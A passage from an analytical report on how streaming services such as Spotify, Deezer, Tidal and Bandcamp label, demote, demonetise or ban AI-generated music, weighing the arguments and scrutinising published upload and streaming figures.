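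The reviewers start with artists whose audiences have passed thresholds that Spotify doesn't specify on its help page. The company says the thresholds keep the number of profiles manageable and the reviews accurate. In August it said the badges would still cover the vast majority of profiles that users visit.

If the reviewers decide that a profile is an AI Persona, they give it a "Likely AI Persona" badge and notify the artist. The artist can appeal the finding or confirm it, which removes the word "Likely" from the badge. If the artist does nothing, the badge stays. Spotify makes the final decision and may review a profile again if its name, picture or biography changes.

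The badge appears on the artist's profile, in mobile search results and beside the artist's name in playlists. Tapping it shows whether the artist disclosed the persona or Spotify identified it. In August, Spotify also promised that listeners would be able to report suspected personas "in the coming months". These reports could alert reviewers to profiles they would otherwise find late or miss entirely.

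The badge matters most because Spotify generally does not recommend artists who have it. Spotify makes an exception for listeners who show "intentional engagement signals", but its only example is following such an artist. It is unclear whether someone who plays the same song every morning without following the artist would qualify, or whether following one AI Persona makes Spotify more likely to recommend others.

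Excluding declared personas from recommendations gives uploaders a reason not to declare them. An uploader who declares a new persona in its first week loses recommendations when the persona has no other audience. One who says nothing can keep them until the profile is large enough for a review, and then faces the same exclusion, with the word "likely" on the badge. Spotify avoided this problem with AI Credits by promising that disclosure would not affect a track's ranking. It hopes for similar openness about personas, even though declaring one means losing recommendations.

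### What had changed by October

Stereogum reported that Spotify had labelled thousands of artist profiles by 20 October, about five weeks after the badges were due to appear. It is hard to tell whether that is most of the personas with sizeable audiences without knowing how many profiles the reviewers examined. *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’* (Paul, 2026) reports that another 300,000 artists had the verified badge. An artist with neither badge might be a beginner, a human who doesn't tour, or a persona that nobody has reviewed.

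Much of the October update was about recommendations. McNeal reported that Spotify had changed its recommendation system several times in six months to favour music by human artists. The company said its playlist editors applied the same standard and didn't choose music identified as slop or spam. It deleted tracks for "serious or repeated violations" of its rules.

Spotify said no single signal was enough to identify slop or spam. The company combines how listeners respond to a track with the uploader's habits, the metadata and the results of several outside AI detectors. It acknowledged that the detectors have limitations. It had also begun to look for "spammy playlist networks", which the 2025 announcement hadn't mentioned.

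Spotify also said that the tracks people skipped, ignored or rejected were consistently ones identified as slop or spam. River (2026), in *Spotify Removes Over 50 Million AI 'Slop and Spam' Tracks*, took this to mean that Spotify finds AI songs mainly through listeners' reactions. But if Spotify uses skips to help identify slop, the finding is partly circular. It would be more persuasive if Spotify had first identified the tracks another way, such as by upload patterns, and then looked at the skips.

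Skips also reflect whether people like a song, which has little to do with who made it. Most listeners may skip a difficult record by a human band within the first minute but play a pleasant AI-generated ballad to the end. Spotify's use of several signals should give the band some protection, since the band presumably doesn't show other signs of spam, such as uploading hundreds of near-identical tracks.

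In 2025 Spotify said it treated all music equally regardless of the tools used to make it, and it still pays royalties on that basis. But in August 2026 it said it tuned its algorithms "to highlight authentic human artists". AI detectors are now among the signals it uses to decide what to recommend, so sounding AI-generated can count against a track, though it isn't enough on its own. Spotify's claim that it acts only against deception and spam is therefore more accurate for royalties and the catalogue than for recommendations.

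### Three profiles under the rules

Suppose the person with the soul ballad invents a singer for it and generates a photorealistic portrait of her with AI. The voice doesn't resemble any real singer's, so the impersonation rule doesn't apply. AI credits for the vocals and instruments are optional. Spotify won't verify the singer because she doesn't exist outside the service, but unverified artists can still appear in recommendations.

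The singer at first has too few listeners for a review, so unless the uploader declares her as an AI Persona, the ballad can turn up in Discover Weekly like any other song. If it becomes popular enough, reviewers examine the profile, find no sign of a real person and apply the "Likely AI Persona" badge. Spotify then recommends her only to people who have shown they want to hear her. Her songs stay on the service and still earn royalties if they qualify. An uploader with 50 such singers, each below the threshold, might never get a badge, although the spam filter could detect that one account was delivering so much music.

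An account might release AI-generated piano music for studying under the name Quiet Harbour Piano, with a misty lake as its profile picture. It doesn't present a photorealistic human, so Spotify's definition gives reviewers no reason to apply the badge. It is also unlikely to get the verified tick unless it can point to concerts or other evidence of a real artist.

Spotify's response depends on the uploader's behaviour. An account that uploads 400 tracks in a week, many of them duplicates, risks losing its recommendations and, after serious or repeated violations, having the tracks removed. An account that releases one album a month may escape the filter. People rarely skip piano music while studying, so the listening data may even count in the account's favour, and the detectors are most likely to flag it. Spotify could reply that this account doesn't use an invented face to deceive listeners,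 and that human composers also release background music under invented names. That reply is consistent with Spotify's principles, but it means the badge does little to address background listening, where AI can most easily replace people.

The last profile belongs to a songwriter who performs under her own name, with real photographs and a few concerts a year. She writes and plays everything herself but doesn't like her voice, so she uses an AI-generated one. She isn't an AI Persona, and Spotify can verify her if she meets the other criteria. Houghton explains that people who use AI as a tool keep their verified status as long as they present themselves authentically. She can disclose the voice through her distributor, and Spotify has promised not to rank her lower for it.

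If she uses a clone of a famous singer's voice, Spotify allows the recording only with that singer's permission. Without it, the recording breaks the impersonation rule, even if she credits the clone honestly. If she later stopped writing and playing and had a generator produce entire albums, the badge still wouldn't apply, because the profile would still represent a real person.

### The objections to the badge

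That last possibility prompts the most common criticism of the badge, that it covers identity and not sound. The distributor RouteNote explained to its customers that the same limit protects musicians who use AI mastering or Auto-Tune.

Spotify replies that it has other tools for the music itself, AI Credits and SongDNA. That is a fair description of how it divides the work, but its labeling of music is weaker than its labeling of personas. Its staff look for undeclared AI personas and can label them against the artist's wishes, whereas the label listeners see for the music depends on what the artist chooses to disclose. The badge is therefore much more help to a listener who minds being fooled by a fake singer than to one who doesn't want to hear generated music.

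An uploader could also avoid the definition by giving the invented soul singer a drawn portrait instead of a photorealistic one. Spotify might reasonably say that this removes the fake photograph, which is the problem it set out to deal with. But listeners could still mistake her voice for a human one, particularly if the biography describes her childhood.

Another objection is that credits depend on honesty. Paul noted that Spotify's and Apple Music's earlier features for identifying AI-generated content relied largely on artists and distributors disclosing it. Spotify can point to the number of credits it receives and to its promise not to penalise disclosure. Both help with musicians who have nothing to hide, but someone whose income depends on passing as human has no reason to disclose AI use, even if doing so is easy.

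A missing credit is therefore hard to interpret. The musician may not have used AI, may have used it without saying so, or may have a distributor that doesn't yet support the credits, which Spotify is still extending to more companies. When Spotify designed the AI Persona badge, it recognised the weakness of relying on honesty and said it wouldn't depend on self-disclosure alone. It hasn't done the same for the credits, presumably because checking them would mean judging the sound.

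Critics also object that an AI Persona's music stays in the catalogue and can still earn royalties. Houghton reported that by October Tidal had stopped paying for fully AI-generated music. Spotify's answer follows from its 2025 description of itself as a platform for licensed music that pays according to what people listen to. A listener who knows that the soul singer doesn't exist and plays her music anyway hasn't been deceived, and by Spotify's reasoning the stream is worth as much as any other.

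The default exclusion will still reduce what most personas earn, because few new listeners will come across them. It should do the least damage to personas that were already popular. A persona that had 200,000 followers before the badge arrived can still reach them through recommendations and pick up new listeners from social media and from playlists that Spotify doesn't control.

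## The cases for stricter rules and for looser ones

Popular AI-generated singers can keep earning royalties on Spotify, but Tidal has paid none for fully AI-generated songs since June 2026 and will start deleting them on 9 December. Supporters of stricter rules want other services to remove such music, stop paying for it, or at least let listeners hide it. Opponents think a song deserves the same treatment however it was made, and some object even to labelling AI-generated songs.

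### Bandcamp, Tidal and Deezer

Bandcamp announced its ban in January 2026 in a post titled "Keep Bandcamp Human". Rolling Stone UK quoted the company as saying that music is "much more than a product to be consumed" and reported its view that fans should be confident that humans created what they find on the site. Bandcamp also forbids AI imitations of an artist or a style. Users can report music that sounds heavily AI-generated, and the company may remove it on suspicion alone, according to The Decoder's *Bandcamp bans AI-generated music*. That is hard on musicians who are wrongly suspected, since it is difficult to prove that they didn't use a generator.

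Bandcamp sells music instead of paying by the stream, so bots pose little threat to it. Its ban protects buyers' belief that a person made the music. Beatport, a download shop for DJs, also bans AI music (Ross, 2026, *Apple Music to introduce tag for AI-generated tracks*).

Tidal tried milder measures first. In June 2026 it said it would label fully AI-generated tracks and stop paying royalties on them, but leave them on the service. According to 404 Media, Tidal said artists should have "the freedom to create with AI tools" and listeners should be able to choose what they hear. By November it had decided to remove the tracks. Robert Andersen, who leads Tidal's music business, said that tagging and withholding royalties hadn't been enough and that about 29 million songs would be gone by the new year (Giella, 2026, *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*).

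Withholding royalties probably did little to discourage uploaders, because someone who can still earn money from Spotify has no reason to ask their distributor to exclude Tidal. Tidal will now also reject songs that distributors declare to be wholly AI-generated. Boles (2026), in *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*, suggests watching whether the AI share of deliveries falls after the deadline, which would show whether the ban is working at the point of delivery.

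Tidal's ban does not cover AI-assisted music. In its *AI Policy*, a help page from before the ban, Tidal said it acted only on wholly AI-generated recordings because detectors have limits and it wanted to avoid false positives. It accepted that a track that was 99 percent AI-generated might go unlabelled. Read literally, the ban could allow someone to generate a song, record a real tambourine over it and keep it on the service. Bandcamp's wider ban closes that loophole but requires someone to decide how much AI is "substantial".

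Deezer still accepts AI-generated music, but it tags the albums, keeps them out of recommendations and no longer stores high-resolution copies of the tracks, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). In July, in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), Deezer added that it would delete AI tracks involved in streaming fraud and any that nobody had played for at least six months. The six-month rule is easy to satisfy, since on a literal reading a friend who plays the song every few months could keep it from being deleted. But the rule applies only to AI tracks, so a beginner's own recording would not be deleted under it even if nobody played it for years.

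Before the end of 2026, Deezer will also give users a switch that removes fully AI-generated tracks and albums, and the artists behind them, from search results. Nearly half of streaming users in a survey Deezer commissioned wanted such a filter (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Deezer refuses to pay royalties on fraudulent streams of any kind of music, but it hasn't demonetised AI tracks in general, which it says would need "careful consideration".

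### The lighter rules elsewhere

YouTube moved towards stricter rules in late 2026. In October it began labelling songs on YouTube Music that a generative model had "primarily" created (McNeal, 2026, *Hate AI songs?*). It is also developing a filter to remove them (ROMBO Magazine, 2026, *YouTube Starts Labelling AI-Generated Music, With a Listener Filter Still to Come*). On 4 December it announced that fully AI-generated songs would lose their share of revenue from YouTube Music and Premium subscriptions. These songs keep their advertising revenue (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*). Songs that use AI only as a production aid still qualify for both subscription and advertising revenue (Boles, 2026, *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts*).

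Apple relies on the companies that deliver music to it to disclose the use of AI. In August it told them they must tag any recording, composition, artwork or video in which AI created "a material portion", and that listeners would see a "Made With AI" label later in the year. Apple doesn't use a detector to decide which tracks get the label, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music to slap AI labels on Suno tracks*. RAIN News' *How the biggest music streamers handle AI content* criticized Apple for leaving "material portion" vague.

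Giella found that Amazon Music has systems against deception, spam and impersonation but no other explicit policy on AI music. Houghton wrote in October that Apple and Amazon also require legal proof of consent for training data. Apple's August memo mentions only tags, so it is doubtful that either company checks what a generator was trained on.

| Service | Fully AI-generated music | Who identifies it | Royalties |
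|---|---|---|---|
| Bandcamp | Ban, including music that is AI-generated "in substantial part" | Users and Bandcamp's reviewers | None, since it can't be on sale |
| Tidal | Ban from 9 December 2026 | Detector and distributors | None since June 2026 |
| Deezer | Tag, no recommendations, search filter due by end of 2026, some deletions | Deezer's detector | Yes, except for fraudulent streams |
| YouTube Music | Label; filter in development | Uploaders must disclose AI use | Advertising only |
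| Apple Music | "Made With AI" label announced for 2026 | Labels and distributors | No AI rule in the August memo |
| Amazon Music | No explicit rule | Systems against deception and spam | No explicit rule |
| Spotify | Badge for AI Personas; optional credits for the music | Spotify's reviewers for personas, artists for credits | Same as other music |

In practice, streaming services label AI music inconsistently. In December, The Guardian obtained a report by one of the three major record companies showing that AI-generated tracks with millions of plays still had no label on several services. Houghton (2026) says in *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* that the same release, including music by Sienna Rose, could be labeled on one service but not on another. The report rated Deezer the most consistent. Ed Newton-Rex, a former technology executive who campaigns on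 copyright, told The Guardian that the services were "very permissive" and still relied too much on uploaders to admit using AI.

### The reasons for restricting AI music

One reason for stricter rules is that companies train generators on large numbers of existing recordings, and many musicians object that nobody asked or paid them. The generated songs also compete with theirs for the same royalty pool. Tidal says 94 percent of the tracks it has tagged come from Suno, so a dispute over that company's training data could affect nearly all of them. The British MP Tom Morrison has called for a national investigation and faster copyright reform aimed at generators like Suno.

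This complaint is serious, but none of the services' rules really follows from it. Tidal acknowledged in June that there was debate over whether music from "fairly and properly licensed" models should earn royalties, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*. Its ban covers wholly AI-generated music, with no stated exception for licensed generators. A singer who records her own vocals over a backing track from an unlicensed generator can stay on Tidal and get paid. If training without permission is the problem, courts and lawmakers can address it more directly by acting against the company that did the training.

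Another reason for stricter rules is that AI music displaces human work. Tidal says musicians should be able to release a song without finding it "buried under tracks no one asked for", and YouTube says AI music was taking money from human artists. That may be why YouTube's restriction applies to subscription revenue, which goes into a shared pool, and not to advertising revenue, which can go to the particular video that earned it.

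Tidal's own figures don't fit its argument well, though. It says 96 percent of the tagged tracks had no streams in the previous three months, so those tracks can't have taken any royalties in that time, although they can clutter search pages. The remaining 4 percent comes to about a million tracks, and Tidal hasn't published how much people listen to them. Supporters of a ban can reply that it makes sense to act before the audience grows. Barmack (2026), in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, puts AI music at under half a percent of listening and writes that the platforms are betting this may not last.

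The last main reason is fraud. Deezer says fraud is evidently the main purpose of uploading fully AI-generated tracks, since up to 85 percent of streams of those tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. But a few operators with many bots could produce most of the fraudulent streams while thousands of other uploaders did nothing wrong. Deezer already refuses to pay for the fake streams it detects. To justify also removing all fully AI-generated tracks, a service would have to show that it misses too much fraud to deal with uploaders individually.

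### The trouble with a ban

A ban means taking some human-made records off the service by mistake, which is a more serious error than labelling them wrongly. Tidal uses software from the French company Ircam Amplify, whose chief executive has put its false positive rate below 0.02 percent. Tidal has tagged 27 million tracks, or 6.3 percent of its catalogue, which leaves about 400 million others. If the software checked them all and made mistakes at the full 0.02 percent, it would wrongly flag about 80,000 human-made tracks.

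Tidal's help page gave artists a form for appealing against a wrong AI tag, so Tidal could reply that its mistakes are reversible. But when Boles wrote about the ban in November, none of the news reports described an appeals process for deletions, and Boles wanted one in writing before 9 December. That seems a modest request, since a service willing to delete 29 million songs should be able to explain how to get one restored.

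Bandcamp seems to rely on user reports and manual review for enforcement, which the law firm CMS considers a notable limitation because most people can't identify AI music by ear. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, a former chief executive of the trade body UK Music, disagrees that AI music is too hard to police, and points to what Deezer, Tidal and YouTube have already done. Those examples show that services can act, though the leaked report suggests they don't yet police AI music reliably.

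A ban also affects people who like the music. Under Tidal's June policy, listeners could still find and play AI-generated songs, though the makers earned nothing. GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026) points out that listeners will lose this choice. The usual answer is that a service may choose what it carries and listeners can go elsewhere. That holds while Tidal is a small service with large competitors, but Andersen wants those competitors to do the same, and if they all did, listeners would have nowhere else to go.

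Deezer's switch avoids this problem by letting people who dislike AI music hide it, while everyone else can still hear it. But it doesn't change how the money is shared, so it won't do much to satisfy people who think AI music takes royalties from musicians.

### The case for judging the song

One argument for looser rules is that AI generators let more people make music. Recording a song used to require either the ability to play and sing or the money to hire people who could. A care worker who writes lyrics on the bus may have neither, but with a generator she can hear her words sung that evening. According to Baldin (2026), Suno co-founder Mikey Shulman says more than 100 million people have made music with Suno, including on the free version. Only two million of them pay, so most are probably playing around with no career in mind, but it would be hard to call them all spammers.

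Critics can answer that no streaming service stops anyone from using Suno. The care worker can still make her song and send it to her friends, and Tidal's rule affects only whether she can release it there. But few people would accept that answer from a service that refused amateur guitarists, because being able to make music is worth less if streaming services won't carry it.

Some AI acts have also found real listeners. PYMNTS's *Who Made This Song?* reports that "Walk My Walk", by an invented country singer called Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart in 2025. That chart counts downloads, which few people buy now, so a song can top it with few sales. Xania Monet, an AI-generated R&B singer, is a stronger example. Hot Press reported in 2025 that Monet had passed 17 million streams, earned an estimated €42,800 in under two months, and signed a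 multimillion-dollar deal with the label Hallwood Media after a bidding war.

Supporters of looser rules argue that if people enjoy Monet's songs, a streaming service shouldn't tell them not to. They also argue that a service doesn't need a special rule against bad AI music, because hardly anyone plays it. Tidal would lose few plays by banning AI music, but the same low listening figures make a ban look unnecessary.

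This argument assumes that listeners get a fair chance to decide, and they don't. Deezer attributes the small audience for AI music partly to its own decision not to recommend it, so low listening there is weak evidence of what people would choose. PYMNTS writes that few listeners knew a machine had created "Walk My Walk", and some buyers might not have bought it if they had known. A supporter of equal treatment can say that the buyers liked the song and nothing else matters, while a critic can say that they thought they were supporting a singer.

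### How far the precedents go

Spotify's comparison of AI with synthesizers and Auto-Tune also supports looser rules. CMS adds that software already corrects pitch, stretches time and isolates vocals, and that AI may become another such tool. This argument is persuasive for AI-assisted music, and most services accept it. Even Bandcamp's ban leaves room for small amounts of AI.

The drum machine is also a partial precedent for fully AI-generated music. Drum machines took work from drummers, yet no streaming service refuses to pay royalties on records that use them. If taking work from musicians were enough to disqualify a recording, a lot of 1980s pop music would be disqualified too. People who want to withhold royalties from AI music therefore need another reason.

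Volume is a plausible reason to treat AI differently from the synthesizer. A synthesizer could replace an orchestra, but somebody still had to write the tune and play it, which limited how many records one person could make. According to a Billboard report that Baldin cites, Suno produces seven million songs a day. At three minutes each, one day's output would take about 40 years to play. Most of those songs never reach a streaming service, but even a small fraction can overwhelm one, judging by Deezer's upload figures. Volume alone doesn't justify a rule about AI, though, because a service could instead charge for each upload or limit how many songs an account can release in a month. Someone with only one song to release would hardly notice either measure.

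The comparison fails more clearly over training data, because a synthesizer doesn't need anyone's recordings to make a sound. Sampling is closer, since a producer takes a piece of an existing record, and the music industry came to require permission and payment for that. This precedent supports the critics, at least where the generator's maker had no licence. But it is harder to apply to generated music, because listeners can recognize a drum break sampled in a hip-hop track more easily than they can tell which of a million recordings shaped a generated chorus.

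An AI generator can supply a singer who doesn't exist, whereas Auto-Tune alters a real person's voice. This difference is less convincing than it seems, because pop music has always had stage names and made-up biographies, and Spotify's ghost artists had invented identities without AI. But with AI, one person can now invent a convincing voice, face and life story in an afternoon. Spotify's labelling of the identity addresses this directly without restricting the music.

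### What a label does to a song

Some people who make music with AI think even a label is unfair. In May 2026, YouTube began automatically labelling videos with significant photorealistic AI content when uploaders hadn't disclosed it. *YouTube Now Auto-Labels AI Videos (What Musicians Must Know)*, on the website OneMoreShot, told musicians they could no longer decide whether their AI videos carried "a scarlet letter". The phrase is melodramatic, but some evidence supports the complaint. A study published in March found that listeners engaged less deeply with music labelled as AI-generated even when a human had composed it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*.

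Opponents of labels can say that the study shows prejudice, since listeners were reacting to the label rather than the sound. Supporters can say it shows that people care where music comes from and should therefore be told. The study can't establish which side is right, but it does show that a human musician could lose listeners if their music were mistakenly labeled as AI-generated.

On some services, uploaders who honestly disclose AI use can now lose money as well as listeners. YouTube promised on its help page, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, that disclosure wouldn't affect a video's eligibility to earn money. For fully AI-generated songs, that promise is hard to reconcile with the December rule. Campaigners like Newton-Rex and people who sell AI music tools agree on little else, but both have reason to distrust a system that relies on uploaders to disclose AI use. Campaigners would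 replace it with detection, which would give honest uploaders some protection against being undercut but wouldn't remove the stigma.

### What perfect data would leave open

If every detector were perfect, every generator had a licence for its training data, and nobody ran bots, Deezer would lose most of its reasons for treating AI music differently. Tidal would lose several of its own, since it has based much of its case on impersonation and diverted royalties, but it would still object to human artists being crowded out by the volume of AI music. Bandcamp's position would hardly change, because it believes that music is a connection between people.

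People would also still disagree about what royalties are for. An AI-generated ballad that someone plays 50 times deserves the same royalties as any other song played 50 times if royalties are a payment for listening, but not if they are meant to help musicians make a living. Better data could show how much money is at stake, and many people might stop arguing if the amount were very small. But the data couldn't be used to decide which purpose a streaming service ought to serve.

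People can also agree on the facts and still disagree about whether listeners have a right to know how a song was made. Someone who buys a bowl believing it is handmade may feel cheated on learning that it came from a factory, even if it is just as good. Another buyer only wants something to eat soup from. A label helps the first buyer but puts the maker of the factory bowl at some disadvantage, which people may consider fair or unfair.

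## How much AI music is uploaded and how much is heard

Most public data on the volume of AI-generated music comes from Deezer, which has run a detector on its uploads since January 2025 and reports the results every few months. Spotify is far larger but has published much less, and news reports have often misread its numbers.

### Deezer's count of uploads

Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and 20,000 by April, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* (2025). Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) reported more than 30,000 a day by September, and Deezer (2025) reported 50,000 in November. Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer* (2026) gives 60,000 for January 2026. Deezer reported 75,000 in April 2026, and the figure was about 90,000 by June.

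| Month | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 90,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 75,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 95,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 95,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | About 90,000 |

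The last column is calculated from the two before it. If 50,000 tracks are 34 percent of the total, the total is about 147,000, and roughly 95,000 of those are tracks Deezer didn't class as fully AI-generated. Deezer's figures are rounded, so the September dip may not be real. But the number of these other tracks has stayed within a fairly narrow range while AI uploads grew ninefold. Musicians seem to be releasing about as much as before, and nearly all the growth has come from AI.

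Deezer announced in July that AI music had "surpassed 50%" of new uploads, and specified in its notes to editors that this was true on peak days. The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) left out that detail and reported a majority for the whole of June. The average for the month may have been a little under half. Deezer gave the same figures in October, in almost the same words, so either uploads had levelled off over the summer or the company had reused its July statement without updating it.

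Deezer's running total is higher than its daily figures would suggest. It detected more than 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and Wendel reports more than 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. That leaves over 28 million for the first eight months of 2026, or nearly 120,000 a day, well above any daily figure Deezer has published. The most likely explanation is that the detector also found older AI tracks already in the catalogue, though Deezer doesn't say so. If so, the daily figures are still a fair guide to how many AI tracks are being uploaded.

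None of these counts includes AI-assisted music. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that such tracks are still harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026). A song with a human singer and an AI-generated backing track would probably fall among the "other tracks" in the table, so the amount of music made with some AI must be higher.

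### Other services

Apple Music's executives say that more than a third of its uploads are fully AI-generated, The Next Web reports. This is lower than Deezer's share, but the two companies may use different detectors and count different deliveries. Apple's figure comes from its own data, so Deezer is unlikely to be the only service with this problem.

Spotify says it receives about 100,000 songs a day, while Deezer's figures imply roughly 180,000, even though distributors deliver the same recordings to many services at once. Spotify may be repeating an old round number, or it may leave out recordings that it or the distributors block early. Because the totals differ, dividing Deezer's 90,000 AI tracks by Spotify's 100,000 songs does not show that 90 percent of Spotify's new music is AI-generated. TechSpot's report that bots upload all 100,000 is implausible, since it would mean that none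 of the new music is by people.

Even if half of new uploads are AI-generated, AI music makes up a much smaller share of a service's catalogue, because the catalogue includes decades of recordings from before Suno existed. Tidal had tagged 6.3 percent of its catalogue as AI-generated when it announced its ban.

### How much of it people play

AI music makes up a much smaller share of streams than of uploads on Deezer. In late 2025, Deezer put it at about 0.5 percent of all streams. By July 2026, that share was 1 to 3 percent.

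Many of those streams didn't involve a listener. Deezer puts the fraud rate at up to 85 percent, and at that rate only about 15 percent of the streams come from people who chose to play the music or let it run. If AI tracks account for 1 to 3 percent of all streams, then people hearing them would account for 0.15 to 0.45 percent, or between one stream in 670 and one in 220.

This estimate is rough because it combines a share of streams from 2026 with a fraud rate from 2025, and because "up to 85 percent" is a maximum. Deezer's earlier estimate was up to 70 percent, and at that rate genuine listening would be between 0.3 and 0.9 percent. On the other hand, Deezer can exclude only the fraud it detects, so any bot streams it misses are counted here as genuine listening.

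It is also hard to tell whether the real audience for AI music on Deezer is growing. In late 2025, AI music made up 0.5 percent of streams and 70 percent of those were fraudulent, so genuine listening was about 0.15 percent of all streams. That share has not grown since then if AI music now makes up 1 percent of streams, the low end of the range, and has tripled if it makes up 3 percent.

Comparing AI music's half of uploads with its 1 to 3 percent of streams exaggerates how unpopular it is. The uploads are all new, but the streams cover the whole catalogue, including older music such as the Beatles. Most new songs by unknown human musicians get very few plays too. A fairer test would compare how many plays AI-generated and human-made tracks uploaded in the same month got over the following year. Deezer has the data for this, but its announcements don't include the comparison.

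The 85 percent fraud figure is a share of AI music's streams on Deezer, not of the AI tracks uploaded there, though The Next Web wrote in a headline that most of the uploaded AI music "is fraud". AI music also doesn't account for most of the fraud on Deezer, which found that 8 percent of all its streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Even if AI tracks had taken 3 percent of streams that year, and 85 percent of those had been fake, they would have supplied only about 2.6 of the 8 percentage points.

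### Why Deezer's share may not hold for Spotify

Deezer has kept detected AI tracks out of its recommendations since January 2025, so its users generally find them through search, links or other users' playlists.

Spotify had no comparable rule for most of that period and didn't stop recommending AI Personas until September 2026. Genuine listening to AI music is therefore probably higher on Spotify than on Deezer, but the public data aren't sufficient to estimate how much higher.

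According to Music Business Worldwide, Spotify's Duboff said at a press briefing in September 2025 that tracks which appeared to be mainly prompt-generated had a "de minimis level of engagement", meaning one too small to matter. He gave no number, but explained that music which takes little effort to make tends to be poor and doesn't find an audience. To reach this conclusion, Spotify must have had some way of identifying prompt-generated tracks, even if it was only good enough for an estimate.

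Some AI acts appeared to have found an audience by then. Aventhis, an AI country act, had more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify in June 2025, though that fell to 520,000 by September. Blow Records, which Music Business Worldwide described as seemingly AI-generated, had 1.7 million monthly listeners and more than 11 million plays on its biggest track. These are good numbers for a band but a tiny share of all listening on Spotify, so they don't disprove Duboff's claim. Some of the plays may also have come from bots.

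Spotify hasn't published the AI share of its uploads or its streams. Its closest published figure is a count of voluntary AI credits. Spotify could settle how much AI music is heard on its service by publishing the AI share of streams, before and after removing fraud.

### What Spotify's removals count

The best-known number in the dispute is the 75 million tracks that Spotify said in September 2025 it had removed over the previous 12 months. The number covers spam of every kind. Spotify called those months "a period marked by the explosion of generative AI tools", which suggests a link to AI, but it didn't say how many of the tracks were AI-generated.

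Deezer's figures make it very unlikely that all 75 million tracks Spotify removed were AI-generated. The same distributors supply both services, but Deezer's detector found 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, less than a fifth as many. Spotify receives about 100,000 songs a day, so 75 million is also about twice what it receives in a year. It must have removed older recordings as well, or many tracks that it doesn't include in the daily figure.

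News sites misreported the number in July 2026, and some did so again in October, when Spotify mentioned it in an update on its recommendations. Houghton wrote that the deletions happened "earlier this year". Paul reported them under a headline about songs identified as "AI-Generated Slop or Spam". EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) was more careful, noting that Spotify hadn't specified the period.

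Spotify is partly to blame for this. It has used the same number for more than a year, most recently alongside new measures against AI slop and without a date. If it had kept deleting spam at the original rate, the total would have been around 150 million by October 2026. Spotify may not have updated the count, or it may have deleted far fewer tracks in the second year, perhaps because the spam filter or the distributors now stop more of them.

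Holt (2026) points out in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* that Spotify hasn't necessarily deleted the 50 million tracks it stopped recommending. A listener could still search for one and play it. The headline on McNeal's report said that Spotify had "wiped" tens of millions of fake tracks, which fits the 75 million better than the 50 million. McNeal says Spotify excluded the tracks over the past year, while EconoTimes says it did so in 2026.

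Adding Spotify's two numbers to get 125 million tracks could count some of them twice, since Spotify may have stopped recommending a track and deleted it later. The total also wouldn't show how many tracks are AI-generated, because the 50 million are "slop and spam" and Spotify hasn't said how many of them are AI-generated. Deezer excluded 42 million tracks from recommendations solely because its detector classed them as fully AI-generated, so its total isn't directly comparable with Spotify's.

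### The volunteer trackers

Spotify doesn't publish what share of its uploads or listening is AI music, so two small websites have tried to measure it from outside. Graeme Fulton, who runs one of them, SoullessMusic, told 404 Media that he hadn't known which music was AI-generated and that he kept seeing Instagram videos by artists whose songs had been copied.

Users submit Spotify tracks they suspect are AI-generated to SoullessMusic, a database of artists. Fulton runs the tracks through a detector he built from open-source models. The site also checks each track's metadata for tags left by a particular generator, and a script looks for a Wikipedia entry on the artist. Fulton reviews each submission before adding it. The site lists Slime Dot, the avatar that GQ mistook for a person, as "almost certainly AI" based on three tracks and the large number released in a short time.

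SlopTracker users upload a file or paste a Spotify link, and the site returns the probability that the track is AI-generated. It gave a 95 percent chance that Suno had generated Slime Dot's track "Fully". The site also tracks AI music on playlists that Spotify curates.

The two sites agree on some cases that can be checked in another way. An account called Qajar Jazz releases hours of Iranian jazz every week and has nearly 30,000 monthly listeners on Spotify. Both sites class it as AI-generated, and its YouTube videos are labelled that way too. But correctly classifying such a prolific account doesn't show how accurate the sites would be with a quiet folk singer. Fulton admits that false positives are "going to happen".

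SoullessMusic also estimates from public streaming data that the artists in its database earn $5.7 million a year, of which $1.5 million goes to one artist, mikeeysmind. SlopTracker estimates that AI artists on Spotify's own playlists are "draining" $0.1188 per second from real artists, or about $3.7 million a year.

Spotify paid out $10 billion for music in 2024. SoullessMusic's total is about 0.06 percent of that, and SlopTracker's is about 0.04 percent. Both are well below AI music's 0.15 to 0.45 percent share of genuine listening on Deezer, as expected, since each site covers only part of the AI music on Spotify. Adding the two totals could count some artists twice, because an artist on an official playlist may also be in Fulton's database.

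These estimates are least reliable as measures of the whole service. SoullessMusic depends on people noticing and reporting an artist, so it probably misses the piano playlists nobody looks at closely. A quarter of its total comes from one act, and a mistake about an act that large would change the result considerably. Outsiders also have to assume a rate per stream, although Spotify doesn't pay a fixed one, and they can't see which streams Spotify has discarded as fraudulent. SlopTracker reports four decimal places, which is more precision than these limits allow. It also describes the money as "draining", which implies that all of it would otherwise have gone to human musicians.

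The sites are more convincing about individual artists, because anyone can look up an artist such as Slime Dot, see the reasons for the verdict and listen to the tracks. SlopTracker's list also matters because it covers music that Spotify's own staff or software may have selected.

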